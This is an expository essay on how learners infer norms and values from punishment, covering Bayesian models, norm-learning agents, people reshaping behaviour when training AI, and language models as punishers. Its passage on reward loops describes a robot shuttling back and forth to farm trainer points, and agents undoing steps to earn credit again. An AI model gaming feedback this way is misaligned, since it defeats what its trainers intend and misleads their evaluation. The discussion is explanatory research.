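The learner updates its beliefs in the same way as when it worked out Rosa's motives, but with one more unknown. The wrongness of the act affects the authority's choice only through the justice term, so an observer who is certain that the authority gives justice no weight can learn nothing from the punishment about how wrong the act was.

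### One harsh punishment, three observers

Suppose an authority can only do nothing or punish harshly, and neither choice affects its own payoff. If the act is wrong, the harsh punishment fits and doing nothing is one unit too lenient. If the act is harmless, doing nothing fits and the punishment is one unit too harsh. In both cases, the punishment harms the target by one unit. A fair authority has an α_justice of 1 and no bias, while a biased one has an α_justice of 0 and an α_target of −0.5. With an α₀ of 0.5, a γ of 1 and a consistency of 4, the fair authority punishes a wrong act 88% of the time and a harmless one 12% of the time. The biased authority punishes both 88% of the time.

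Three people with different prior beliefs now see the same harsh punishment:

| Observer | Probability that the act is wrong | Probability that the authority is biased |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts the authority | Rises from 50% to 82% | Rises from 10% to 16% |
| Distrusts the authority | Rises from 50% to 55% | Rises from 80% to 88% |
| Has no view of the authority but thinks the act harmless | Rises from 10% to 16% | Rises from 50% to 82% |

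The punishment is surprising only if the authority is fair and the act is harmless, so it is evidence against that combination. All three observers reason correctly from their starting beliefs. The first is fairly sure that the authority is fair, so she concludes that the act was wrong. The second expected a punishment whatever the target had done, so she learns very little about the act and remains nearly certain that the authority is biased. The third is fairly sure that the act was harmless, so he concludes that the authority is biased.

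### Do people reason this way?

Radkani and colleagues tested the model with invented acts and punishments, so that participants would have no prior opinions about them. In one story, an authority named Paji catches Tudo "daxing" and can take away all, half or none of Tudo's "jats". Participants, all English-speaking adults in the United States, rated how wrong the act was and how just, biased and selfish the authority was. They gave these ratings before learning the authority's choice and again after each possible choice.

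In the first study, 358 people read six stories. Some stories said how much the authority cared about justice, some said how harmful and common the act was, and one said neither. When the authority cared about justice, punishing raised the act's rating on a seven-point wrongness scale by about 1.3 points more than doing nothing did. When the authority didn't particularly care, the difference was about 0.6 points smaller. Radkani and colleagues write that punishment failed to communicate wrongness in that case, but roughly half the effect seems to have remained. That isn't surprising, since an authority who doesn't particularly care about justice may still care a little.

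People also used what they knew about the act to judge the authority. When they knew the act was wrong, an authority who punished it seemed more concerned with justice than one who did nothing, by 2.2 points. When they knew it was harmless, punishing made the authority seem less concerned with justice, by about 1.5 points. Authorities who ignored a wrong act seemed biased in the target's favour, so they couldn't protect their reputations by always being lenient.

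The second study, with 535 people, varied whether the authority was the target's ally or competitor. People learned more about the act when an ally punished it or a competitor let it pass, since in both cases the authority went against the expected bias. (Where participants already knew that the authority cared about justice, this result narrowly missed statistical significance.)

The third study, with 361 people, varied whether the authority paid or profited from punishing. People saw an authority that acted against its own interest as more just and less selfish, but the payment did not affect how wrong they thought the act was. They apparently took the payment as evidence about the punisher, not the rule. However, they had already learned from the stories whether the act was wrong, so their opinions had little room to change.

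Earlier theories had linked punishment either to the act or to the punisher's reputation. Radkani and colleagues turned these theories into simple regressions that predicted each belief on its own, using the harm to the target and, in some versions, the authority's own gains and losses. They fitted all the models to the first study and used them to predict how beliefs would change in the other two. The table shows the correlations between predicted and actual changes.

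| Belief about | Joint model | Harm to the target | Harm and the authority's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness of the act | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Concern for justice | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Bias | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Selfishness | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.49 |

These are correlations between averages for each story and response, so they don't show how well the model describes any one person. The rival models were also rather weak. The joint model still did better when Radkani and colleagues added people's initial belief about the thing being predicted to the rivals, but a regression in which trust in the authority changed the effect of punishment would have been a tougher test. The joint model also doesn't predict that people would think authorities who punished unjustly were more selfish, as they did.

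### Repeated punishment can leave people divided

More observations help only if people's starting beliefs allow them to agree. In a fourth study, everyone read that on each of four days, an authority had harshly punished a different person for daxing. One group knew beforehand that daxing was harmful. A second was unsure about daxing but knew that the authority cared about justice. After four punishments, the two groups' average ratings differed by only 0.05 points on the wrongness of daxing and 0.3 on the authority's concern for justice.

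A third group had read that daxing was harmless. After the same four punishments, its ratings differed from the first group's by 2.0 points on wrongness and 1.7 on justice. Neither group had started with a view of the authority, so their disagreement about the act had affected how they judged the person punishing it. *Moral Agreement With Punished Acts Decreases Perceptions of Punisher Legitimacy* (2025) reports five experiments on the same problem. People who agreed with the punished act saw the punisher as less legitimate and became less willing to obey the law.

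An artificial learner can get stuck in the same way. If it starts out convinced that judges are fair, it will take every sentence as proof of a crime. It needs separate evidence about the authority, such as how the authority treats a friend who does the same thing. In the example above, suppose that a biased authority would protect a friend as strongly as it would hurt an enemy, and that the authority lets a friend off. The observer who trusted the authority now puts the probability of bias at 45%, and her belief that the act is wrong falls from 82% back to 50%.

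### Agents that learn what their group punishes

A learner can also look for the rule without modelling the punisher. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, built agents that see a shared record of who punished whom and in what circumstances. An agent punishes another by zapping it with a beam. Whenever one agent is close enough to zap another, a zap counts in the record as disapproval and anything else counts as approval.

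Each agent trains its own classifier, a small neural network that predicts from an image of the scene whether a zap will follow. Training minimises

L = −average of [z·log Ψ(c) + (1 − z)·log(1 − Ψ(c))]

where c is the scene, z is 1 for a zap and 0 otherwise, and Ψ(c) is the predicted probability of a zap. The agent then earns a bonus for zapping where the classifier predicts at least a 50% chance of disapproval, and pays a penalty, usually twice as large, for zapping where it doesn't. It earns nothing extra for obeying the rule. It learns to obey because the others zap it when it doesn't.

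Vinitsky and colleagues tested the agents in two games that required them to work and to agree on which work to do. In Allelopathic Harvest, agents plant and eat red, green and blue berries, and each colour grows faster the more of it there is. Half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, and half get twice as much from green. The other game is a version of Clean Up with two kinds of pollution, in which apples grow only if the agents concentrate on cleaning one kind. In both games, an agent's colour shows what work it last did, and grey usually marks a free rider.

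Groups with the classifier earned more in both games than groups of ordinary learning agents, even after counting the harm from punishment. In the berry game, over half of the berries ended up the same colour on average. Agents with the classifier zapped each other about as much as ordinary agents did in the berry game and more in the cleaning game, so the improvement came from how they used punishment. Agents that learned only from the zaps they saw themselves also did better than ordinary agents, but not as well as those with the full record.

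The agents' success also removed the data they were learning from. Once the group stops doing something, nobody punishes it, and a classifier that keeps training may forget that it was forbidden. Vinitsky and colleagues therefore stopped training the classifier partway through. When they let training continue, the group's earnings rose sharply and then fell. They suspect forgetting, but they couldn't rule out that agents kept zapping each other at random after most of them had started cooperating, which taught the classifier to label cooperation as disapproved.

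### What does it mean when nobody punishes?

A learner that treats every missed chance to punish as approval may misread people. In the steal-and-punish games, most people who never punished agreed at least to some extent that they would have punished if it had been free.

In Bone and Raihani's experiment, when the fee-to-fine ratio for punishment was 1:3, 19% of victims punished a thief who hadn't got ahead of them, and 4% punished someone who hadn't stolen. Since most victims did nothing in both cases, a simple classifier with a 50% threshold would predict that people approve of theft.

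Vinitsky and colleagues' training procedure largely avoids this error. It samples zaps and non-zaps separately and gives the two groups equal weight, however rare zaps are. If thefts and harmless acts were equally common, this weighting would give Bone and Raihani's thieves a score of 64% and the others 24%, so the classifier would mark theft as disapproved. In effect, the classifier measures whether people punish an act more than they punish things in general. The drawback is that it will always find some behaviour that is punished more than average, even if the difference is slight and arises in a group with no rules, where people punish at random.

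A Bayesian learner can use punishment rates to infer whether a rule exists. If 19% of victims punish theft when there is a rule against it and only 4% do when there isn't, one punishment multiplies the odds that the rule exists by 4.75. One failure to punish multiplies them by 0.81/0.96, or about 0.84, so one punishment outweighs about nine failures to punish. If two victims in ten punish, the odds in favour of the rule rise almost sixfold. But for a learner that expects 90% of victims to enforce a real rule, the same ten decisions would favour there being no rule by more than 100,000 to 1.

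People treat a bystander's silence as evidence about whether a rule exists. In one scene from *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, a diner called Bailey leaves a tray on the table, and participants then thought it less likely that there was a rule about returning trays. Their belief in the rule recovered if a bystander asked Bailey to return the tray, but not if the bystander said nothing. The study compared the answers of 200 Americans with several models of how rules and wishes lead to action. A model with both rules and wishes predicted people's conclusions about littering much better than one with wishes alone (correlations of 0.93 and 0.77). For the tray scene, both models had a correlation of 0.94. The evidence for treating a norm as a separate cause of action therefore comes mainly from the littering scene, and from participants' view that a rule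 would change what people did even if their wishes stayed the same.

How much a learner can infer from silence depends on who was present and whether anyone expected them to object. A waiter may say nothing about an abandoned tray because it's his job to collect it. In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) use the term "metanorms" for expectations about who will enforce a norm and how, and they evaluate language models on them. They argue that most alignment work has only taught models which acts people find acceptable. A learner that knew the metanorms could ignore silence from people who weren't expected to object.

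### Learning from people who obey

When a rule works well, a learner may see no sanctions, but many people will be obeying the rule. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Tan, 2024) describes agents that learn rules from this obedience. The agents start with a list of possible rules, such as a ban on taking apples from someone else's territory, or a duty for cleaners to clean the river within 20 steps once it is more than 30% polluted. Each agent knows roughly what the others want and assumes that they all share the same rules. When another agent passes up something it wants, the observer looks for a rule that would explain why.

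For example, suppose an agent that sees an apple takes it 95% of the time if no rule applies and 10% of the time if the apple is off limits. If the agent walks past one apple, that favours the rule by 18 to 1, without any punishment. By comparison, one sanction in Bone and Raihani's experiment favoured a rule by less than 5 to 1.

Oldenburg and Tan report that their agents need orders of magnitude less experience than agents that learn norms from sanctions by trial and error. Part of that advantage comes from having a list of possible rules and the ability to plan, which the trial-and-error agents lack, so the comparison doesn't show how much more informative obedience is than punishment. The agents also see everything the others do. A person who walks past an apple may be full, or may not have noticed it, and an observer who overlooks this will infer rules that don't exist. Each agent also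 assumes that everyone else already knows the rules, which Oldenburg and Tan acknowledge is false when several newcomers are learning from each other. They keep the assumption so that each agent doesn't have to infer what all the others believe.

A learner can infer more from obedience and punishment together than from either alone. Obedience suggests a possible rule, and a sanction helps to distinguish a rule from a shared taste. If nobody in a village eats snails, the villagers may all dislike them, but if they scold a visitor who eats one, they probably have a rule against it.

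### A sanction as a message

So far, learners have treated a sanction as evidence of something hidden, such as a motive or a rule. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, model a person without hidden utilities, as something like a large language model that decides what to do by continuing a pattern. In effect, the person asks what someone like her does in a situation like this one. A sanction adds social information to the context, which makes a different action the likely continuation.

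Suppose someone has a 70% chance of taking an apple. She then remembers a neighbour scolding a child for taking one, and the chance falls to 30%. Nobody has punished her, and the theory doesn't need a number for how much unhappiness a scolding causes. Leibo and colleagues' own example is telling a friend that the prime minister behaved inappropriately. The prime minister never hears the remark, but the friend learns what people expect of prime ministers.

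In standard reinforcement learning, by contrast, a sanction is a number that the learner tries to increase or avoid. In *Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024), for example, a simulated caregiver gives an agent a numerical reward that reflects how pleased the caregiver is, but not why. The agent learns to predict this reward so that it can carry on after the caregiver leaves.

Treating a sanction as a message keeps details that are lost when it is reduced to a single number, including who objected, to whom and in what role. Role matters because the same act can be acceptable for a judge and unacceptable for a defendant. The learner must also find out what counts as disapproval. A car horn may be a rebuke or a warning, and an offensive gesture means nothing to someone who doesn't know it.

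With this approach, a fee no longer measures how strongly the punisher cares. A learner that only adds a 15-pence punishment and a 5-pence one to its context has no obvious way to work out how much more the first punisher cares. The theory is also hard to test against its rivals. Leibo and colleagues say that utility theories may explain many of the same facts, and they prefer their own account because it is simpler. It leaves the researcher fewer numbers to choose, but only because the language model has already learned a huge amount about how people behave, including how they respond to being scolded. Their claims that groups will keep their norms and that newcomers will adopt them are conjectures.

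### Rules that serve nobody

A learner can infer a rule correctly and still be wrong to think that people value it. Leibo and colleagues define a norm as whatever a society's customary sanctions encourage, and they note that some norms do material harm. In the berry game, for example, if the agents happen to plant blue berries early on and zap the free riders, the classifiers learn to label blue as approved, and the group settles on the one colour nobody prefers. Switching to red would double the reward per berry for half the agents and leave the other half no worse off once the new berries had grown.

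A learner that sees only the zaps would conclude that the group values blue berries. One that also estimates what each agent likes to eat could see that the rule makes some of them worse off and benefits none. This is a practical reason to model norms and desires separately, as the Bayesian models do. Separating them doesn't settle cases where some people gain from a rule at others' expense. If villagers punish an outsider for using their well, a learner can work out who gains and who loses, but it needs some further principle to decide whether the rule is fair.

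The number of people who enforce a rule is weaker evidence than it looks, because pooling their sanctions assumes that each person has an independent reason to punish. Vinitsky and colleagues' agents earn a bonus for punishing whatever the group punishes, so a thousand punishments may trace back to a few accidental ones. People also punish with an audience in mind. An earlier model by Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe describes punishers who consider how observers will judge their values and motives. Someone may punish a harmless act just to avoid looking lenient. A sanction that nobody else will hear about, like the hidden fines in Crockett and colleagues' trust game, is better evidence of what the punisher personally objects to.

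### Whose disapproval leaves a record?

Molho found that people with less power tend to gossip about offenders instead of confronting them, so records of open sanctions overrepresent the rules that matter to the powerful. The berry game avoids this problem because every agent has the same beam. Radkani and colleagues' model doesn't include the authority's power to enforce a punishment, which they leave to future versions.

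Suppose an office has 10 managers who object to lateness and 90 other employees who object to managers taking credit for their work. Over a month, each manager has a 50% chance of openly rebuking someone for lateness, and each of the other employees has a 5% chance of openly rebuking a manager for taking credit. The learner will see about 5 rebukes for lateness and 4.5 for taking credit. It would conclude that people in the office mind lateness slightly more, although nine times as many of them object to managers taking credit.

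If the learner knows these probabilities, it can divide each count by the corresponding one, which gives 10 and 90 people. The correction depends heavily on the smaller probability. If the learner assumes that employees speak up 10% of the time when the true figure is 5%, its estimate of their number will be half what it should be. If employees never dare to object, no weighting can recover their view, because their count is zero. The learner then needs other evidence, such as gossip, anonymous complaints, or private interviews.

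## What happens when people's punishments are used to train AI?

Employees who are afraid of their managers hide some of their objections. People who know that a machine will learn from their choices may instead punish more than they otherwise would. A developer who collects those choices to find out what people value will then also collect attempts to change the machine.

### Turning down money to teach an AI

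Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, tested this with the ultimatum game. In their first experiment, 213 people each responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10. Half of the offers appeared on screen as coming from an AI and half as coming from another person. The researchers told 110 participants that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session, and showed them a picture of a webcam as a reminder. The other 103 heard nothing about training.

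People who thought they were training an AI rejected more of the offers classed as unfair ($1 to $3), but the two groups treated offers of $4 to $6 alike. The reported statistics imply a fairly modest difference for unfair offers, about 0.36 standard deviations. Rejecting an offer also cost little. Participants received 5% of what they earned in one randomly chosen round, so turning down $3 cost them 15 cents if that round counted, and less than a cent on average.

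These participants expected to meet the AI again, with more money at stake, so they may have rejected unfair offers to get better ones later. In a second experiment with about 335 people, one group therefore trained an AI that only other participants would meet. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as people who were training an AI for themselves. Both groups rejected more than people who weren't training one, by 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations, which was a larger difference than in the first experiment. Future earnings from the AI can't explain why people trained it for others, although Treiman and colleagues note that participants may have hoped others would do the same for them. Only the training groups saw the webcam, so part of the effect could come from feeling watched.

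*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports the same shift in five studies. The researchers also invited participants back to play again and told them that this time their choices would not be used for training. People who had trained an AI before kept up their changed behaviour. The researchers think it had become a habit, but participants may also have wanted to be consistent, or may not have believed that the training was over.

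It isn't clear how much people think about the AI's future. In *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, an article from WashU, the researchers' university, Kool says participants may not really be considering the consequences. The experiment may just have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. The researchers hadn't asked participants about their motives.

*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) examines this in three experiments in which people trained an AI responder instead of a proposer. In this setup, the selfish strategy is to accept low offers, because the participant earns money immediately and the AI learns to accept low offers when she later makes them. Participants rejected unfair offers anyway, and Treiman and colleagues infer that people rely more on intuition than on deliberation when they train an AI.

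That is good evidence that people weren't calculating how to earn the most money, but weaker evidence that they weren't deliberating. Someone who had thought hard about it and wanted AI responders to reject unfair offers would also have rejected them.

### Which term absorbs the wish to shape the AI?

A learner that ignores this wish will attribute its effect to another motive. Suppose Maya has an α of 0.3, so she mildly dislikes being behind. Under the Fehr and Schmidt formula, accepting x dollars out of 10 is worth x − 0.3(10 − 2x) to her when x is at most 5, and rejecting is worth 0. She therefore accepts any offer above about $1.88.

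Now suppose she learns that she is training an AI, and that a rejection is worth an extra $1.50 to her because it might teach the AI to make better offers. If we write τ (tau) for this amount, she accepts only if

x − α(10 − 2x) > τ

With an α of 0.3 and a τ of 1.5, Maya's lowest acceptable offer rises to about $2.81. A learner whose model leaves out τ can fit that offer only with an α of about 0.64, more than twice the true value. It will then wrongly predict that Maya pays to punish the thief in Game E, which requires an α above 0.5.

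Even unlimited data from the training sessions wouldn't be enough to distinguish Maya from a certain kind of person with no interest in training. If her consistency in the logistic rule is 1 per dollar, her choices depend on 1.6x − 4.5. Someone with an α of 0.64, no interest in training and a consistency of 0.7 per dollar would make choices that depend on the same expression, apart from rounding. For any offer up to an even split, the two people are therefore equally likely to reject it.

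The learner can separate τ from α if it also has data on how Maya plays when nobody is learning from her. The 2024 results suggest collecting those choices before the training begins. Afterwards, the habit may still make her reject more often, and the learner would then mistake part of τ for a lasting dislike of inequality.

The deterrence term, δ·k·p, could represent the wish to shape an AI, since it already covers harm the punisher hopes to prevent. But in that term, the person who pays the fine is also the one who learns from it. In the 2023 experiments, the webcam also appeared next to offers from people. When a participant rejected one of these offers, the person who made it lost the money, but an AI was supposed to learn from the rejection. So k has to be the probability that the AI learns, and p the harm the AI would otherwise do to anyone. If a learner sets k to zero because the human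 proposer won't play again, it will wrongly attribute the motive to α or to the retaliation weight, ρ.

Treiman and colleagues found no significant difference in how often people rejected offers from humans and from AI. Earlier studies had mostly found that people accept more unfair offers from machines. The researchers suggest that the anonymous silhouettes they used may have provoked less feeling than a real person would. In contrast to the earlier studies, *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (2025) found that people made choices that lowered payoffs more when their partner was an AI than when it was human, in five games including the ultimatum game. A learner should therefore record who or what the target was, and not assume that a weight estimated from one kind of target will fit the other.

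A developer who wants to predict which offers people accept in ordinary life should treat τ as an error and remove it, but one who is building an AI to divide money may want to keep it, because it reflects how people want the AI to treat them and others. But τ may also include exaggeration. In the second experiment, people training an AI rejected more $4 offers as well, and some may have been pushing the AI beyond what they thought was fair.

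People can also want to teach a machine harmful behavior rather than fairness. Treiman and colleagues mention Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 to learn from its conversations. Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours because users were deliberately teaching it to be racist and sexist.

The meaning of a rejection also depends on how participants think the AI learns, which Treiman and colleagues didn't tell them. An AI that maximises its own earnings would learn from a rejection to offer more, but one that tries to minimise participants' earnings would learn to repeat the offer, because the rejection left the participant with nothing.

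### Feedback as a message about what to do

People in the ultimatum game train an AI through choices about their own money. A trainer can also reward or punish the AI directly, with praise, points or a thumbs-down.

*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) compares learners that maximise a human trainer's feedback with learners that treat it as a message. The second kind takes a reward to mean that an action was right and a punishment to mean that it was wrong. It then infers which behaviour the trainer is trying to teach, much as an observer infers a rule from a sanction.

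If the task is a single choice, such as which lever to press, both kinds of learner end up doing the same thing. They can differ when the task takes several steps and the learner can go back.

Suppose a robot is two steps from its charging dock. The trainer gives it 1 point for a step towards the dock, takes away 0.5 for a step back, and gives it 3 points for docking, which ends the session. If the robot goes straight to the dock, it collects 4 points. If it steps forward and back again, it gains half a point and can repeat this indefinitely. If it values each step's feedback at 95% of the previous step's, it will shuttle back and forth forever. If it gives later feedback less weight, at 90%, it will go straight to the dock.

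The trainer never intended the shuttling. A learner that treats the points as messages concludes that moving forward is right and moving back is wrong, so it docks. The trainer could also stop the shuttling by taking away a full point for each step back, but only if she notices the loop.

People do create such loops. In an earlier version of this research, *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), Ho, Littman and colleagues asked 39 people to train virtual dogs to follow a path to a house and stay out of the garden. After each move, participants chose a response on a scale from a mild shock (−1) to a few treats (+1). For 36 of the 39, the responses around one six-step loop added up to a positive number, and the average was +1.20. A dog that maximized its total reward would have kept walking around the loop and never entered the house.

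When Ho and colleagues asked participants, 92% said that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to getting nothing. Yet only one participant gave feedback that suits a learner that maximises rewards, so a belief that dogs can't look ahead doesn't explain the feedback people gave.

The communication account doesn't explain everything either. Seventeen participants rewarded the dogs for being on the path even when the dogs were walking away from the house. They may have been teaching that the path is allowed and leaving the direction for later. In another experiment, 37 people each trained one dog that gradually improved, and they gave smaller rewards as it did. The loop still earned the dog a net reward from 24 of them, with an average of +0.67. Some people evidently adjust their feedback to what the learner already knows, and a simple code of right and wrong doesn't account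 for that.

In the 2019 paper, participants also taught learning algorithms that responded to them in real time. Some of these algorithms maximised the feedback and others interpreted it. Ho and colleagues report a strong bias towards communication across all their experiments.

People seem to understand punishment between humans in a similar way. *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) found that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it conveys a message. In *Punishment*, a conference version of the research, people in some situations preferred punishments that caused the target no loss. This fits the behavior of the players who gave up a larger fine to explain a smaller one. A learner that measures disapproval by how much the target loses will therefore underestimate it whenever the punisher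 thinks a rebuke is enough.

The danger of loops depends on how a developer collects feedback. When raters compare complete answers from a chatbot, each answer gets one score, so the chatbot earns nothing for intermediate steps. But if raters score every step of an agent that books travel or edits files, the agent may be able to undo a step and earn credit for repeating it.

### Do language models punish as people do?

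Researchers sometimes use language models as stand-ins for human participants. In studies of sanctions, this works only if the models punish in the same situations as people and respond similarly to the price of punishing.

*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared four models with 1,017 Chinese-speaking adults. In each of 60 rounds, one player divided 30 points with another, keeping between 15 and 20. An onlooker with 10 points could pay a fee of 0 to 9 points to reduce the divider's points to zero. Each model played as 1,017 different onlookers, and the prompt for each gave the age, gender and questionnaire scores of one human participant. The researchers collected the models' answers in June and July 2025.

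All four models punished more often than people. In situations where people punish half the time, the paper's odds ratios imply that o3-mini would punish about 92% of the time, GPT-3.5 about 97% and DeepSeek-R1 about 98%. For DeepSeek-V3, the paper prints an odds ratio of 8.4 beside a coefficient of 18.33. These can't both be right, because the odds ratio should be e raised to the power of the coefficient, which is about 90 million. Coefficients that large usually mean that the model made the same choice almost every time, so the statistical method can't produce a stable estimate.

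People punished more as the division became more unequal. The models rarely punished a 15–15 split and usually punished a 16–14 split, but their punishment changed little as the divider kept even more.

This jump looks like the result of a rule that any unequal split deserves punishment. A wish for equal payoffs explains it poorly. The fine always takes everything, so punishing a 16–14 split leaves the other two players with 0 and 14, which widens the gap between them from 2 points to 14. Even punishing a 20–10 split leaves the gap unchanged at 10 points. The onlooker's own position doesn't explain the jump either, because in the three-player Fehr and Schmidt formula, moving from 15–15 to 16–14 raises the value of a free punishment by only half a point times α.

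The models also responded less to the fee than people did. People punished less as the fee rose, although a point was worth only 0.01 yuan to them. GPT-3.5 instead punished more as the fee rose. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem before answering, responded to the fee more than DeepSeek-V3 did but less than people. The points bought the models nothing, and if a model punishes whatever the fee, a learner can't use the fee to measure how strongly the model objects.

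Liu and colleagues also asked people and models to rate their feelings before deciding whether to punish. Both punished more when they had to give these ratings, and the effect was larger in three of the four models than in people. The paper treats this as causal evidence that models use emotion-like states to decide. It also claims to rule out patterns merely inherited from training text, but the experiment doesn't do this. In human writing, people who say they're angry often go on to punish someone, so a model that has just written down a strongly negative rating may continue that pattern, whether or not it has anything like an emotion.

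*Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions* (Zhou, Wang et al., 2025) tested five models and 54 people in nearly the same game. DeepSeek-V3 again punished unequal splits at a high rate, and the fee had little effect on that rate. Llama 3 punished often, but its rate differed less between mild and severe unfairness. Qwen 2.5 rarely punished. On average, the GPT models, including GPT-3.5, punished about as often as people did.

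The result for GPT-3.5 conflicts with *Outraged AI*, where the same model family punished far more than people did. The papers used different prompts, personas and human samples, any of which could explain the conflict. The two papers also share two researchers, so their agreement about DeepSeek-V3 is less independent than it seems. Zhou and colleagues conclude that language-model agents are sensitive to both unfairness and cost, but their results for DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen 2.5 show that this is not true in general.

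### From 0.2% to nearly half the pie

Models differ even more when they are the ones receiving an unfair offer. *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026), a University of Chicago working paper, asked six models for the lowest share they would accept in the ultimatum game, with totals ranging from $10 to $10,000. The table shows their average answers and the α at which a Fehr and Schmidt player would give the same answer.

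| Model | Lowest acceptable share | Equivalent α |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 46.7% | 7.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.3% | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B distilled version) | 16.5% | 0.25 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11.8% | 0.15 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.0% | 0.12 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.2% | 0.002 |

The lowest offer GPT-5 mini would accept is about 2 cents out of $10, while Mistral 7B's minimum is nearly half. Depending on the model, a researcher who used one as a simulated responder could find almost no aversion to unfair offers, or more than Fehr and Schmidt attribute to anyone.

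The models' responses also varied widely from one prompt to another, which the averages don't show. Llama 3.2 accepted only shares of at least half, except when it was playing for itself against another AI, where it accepted very little. DeepSeek and Gemma accepted smaller shares when more money was at stake, while the larger Llama model required larger ones. A single α can't describe a model whose minimum share changes when the prompt changes the players.

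The contrast with *Outraged AI* may come partly from how each study prompted its models. Araujo and Uhlig asked for a minimum share and a reason, as someone might ask for economic advice, and many of the replies used textbook game theory. Liu and colleagues gave each model a personality and asked how it felt. Punishing someone as an onlooker is also different from rejecting an offer as a victim, and people who do one don't always do the other.

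All the models in these three studies predate 2026, so the figures describe older systems. Liu and colleagues see a trend towards greater cost sensitivity in reasoning models, but it rests on only four models. They compare the trend to child development, which is a loose analogy.

### Where does a model's punishing come from?

These tests show how models behave under particular prompts, but not which training data caused that behavior. A model might punish a 16–14 split because its training data described fairness experiments, because raters preferred answers that condemned unfairness, or because the prompt told it to act like someone sensitive to injustice. Araujo and Uhlig suspect that training on human feedback made some models too generous as proposers, but they didn't compare the same model before and after such training.

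A reward model reflects more than the preferences developers train it on. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten reward models built on two families of language model, Llama and Gemma. They had each model score single words as answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Models built on Llama tended to favour words about individual achievement and freedom, while those built on Gemma tended to favour words about love and relationships.

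The difference appeared even when the preference data and training procedure were identical, and Christian and colleagues traced it to the underlying language models. It was also surprisingly durable when they varied the amount of preference data. They didn't test punishment, but two reward models built on different language models and trained on the same people's sanctions could still rate revenge differently.

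To find out what people's punishments do to an AI, a researcher would have to control the training. She could train two copies of one language model, the first on rejections from people who know they are teaching an AI and the second on rejections from people who don't. If everything else is the same and the first copy then turns down more unfair offers, the trainers' wish to shape the AI caused the difference. She would need to repeat the comparison with another base model to find out whether the size of the effect depends on what the model had learned before this training.

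## Should an AI adopt the wish to retaliate that it finds in people?

An AI that predicts how people respond to theft needs a retaliation term, because without one it will expect Rosa to leave a poorer thief alone. But that doesn't mean the AI should want revenge itself. A chatbot advising a user whose flatmate took £20 will give better advice if it foresees that the user may take something in return. Whether it should help the user retaliate depends on what the AI ought to pursue, which can't be determined from a record of what people do.

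### One fitted model, two uses

With the combined utility, a developer can separate prediction from the AI's goals. She fits all the weights to a person's choices and uses all of them to predict. To set the AI's objective, she then gives each motive a switch, which is 1 if the AI should act on it and 0 if it shouldn't:

objective gain = −fee + Σ (switch × value of the motive), with the sum running over the motives.

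Suppose Lena is the victim of a theft in Game E, and her wish to retaliate makes punishing the thief worth 15 pence to her. The rule against theft adds 3 pence, deterrence adds 2, and her dislike of being behind adds 4. An AI manages her money and decides whether to pay the 10-pence fee to punish.

| Motives in the AI's objective | Value of punishing | After the fee | Does the AI pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
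| All four | 24 | +14 | Yes |
| All except retaliation | 9 | −1 | No |
| The rule and deterrence | 5 | −5 | No |
| Deterrence only | 2 | −8 | No |

The prediction is the same in every row. With a consistency of 0.1 per penny, Lena would pay 80% of the time if she decided for herself. If a developer also removed retaliation from the predictor, the prediction would fall to 48%.

The developer has to fit the full model before she removes any part of it, because otherwise the other weights absorb the effect of retaliation, as α did for Rosa. Suppose a learner has data on Lena only from Game E, and its model includes only a dislike of being behind. It would need an α of 1.2 to make punishing worth 24 pence, although her true α is 0.2. The resulting AI would punish that theft as readily as before. It would also fine a stranger who was 20 pence richer by luck, although closing that gap is worth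 at most 4 pence to Lena, less than half the fee.

An AI that acts for everyone, not just Lena, also has to consider the thief. If it counts his 30 pence as much as her money, punishing must be worth more than 40 pence to her. Her 24 pence isn't enough, and neither is the 36 pence that revenge is worth to Rosa.

### Counting whatever people will pay for

On the revealed-preference view, the AI should leave every switch at 1. If Lena gives up money to punish a thief, then punishing him matters to her, and nobody else is entitled to say it shouldn't. The economist John Harsanyi defended a principle of this kind, preference autonomy, in a chapter of *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, eds., 1982). It makes a person's own wants and preferences the ultimate test of what is good for them.

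De Vita explains in *Individual preferences and social justice* that the principle appeals to people because it rules out paternalism. Suppose an official has one basket of goods to give to either of two equally needy people, one of whom drinks. The principle forbids the official to refuse the drinker just because temperance seems the better preference. De Vita rejects the principle, but accepts that any alternative must also deal with officials who think they know best.

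Harsanyi also proved a theorem that supports counting everyone's preferences. It assumes that each person and the AI choose consistently under uncertainty, and that the AI prefers one option to another whenever everyone does. Under these assumptions, the AI must maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities. *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the theorem to "coherent extrapolated volition", a proposal that an AI should pursue what humanity would want if it knew more and thought more clearly. Under any other rule, the AI may make a choice that is bad for everyone.

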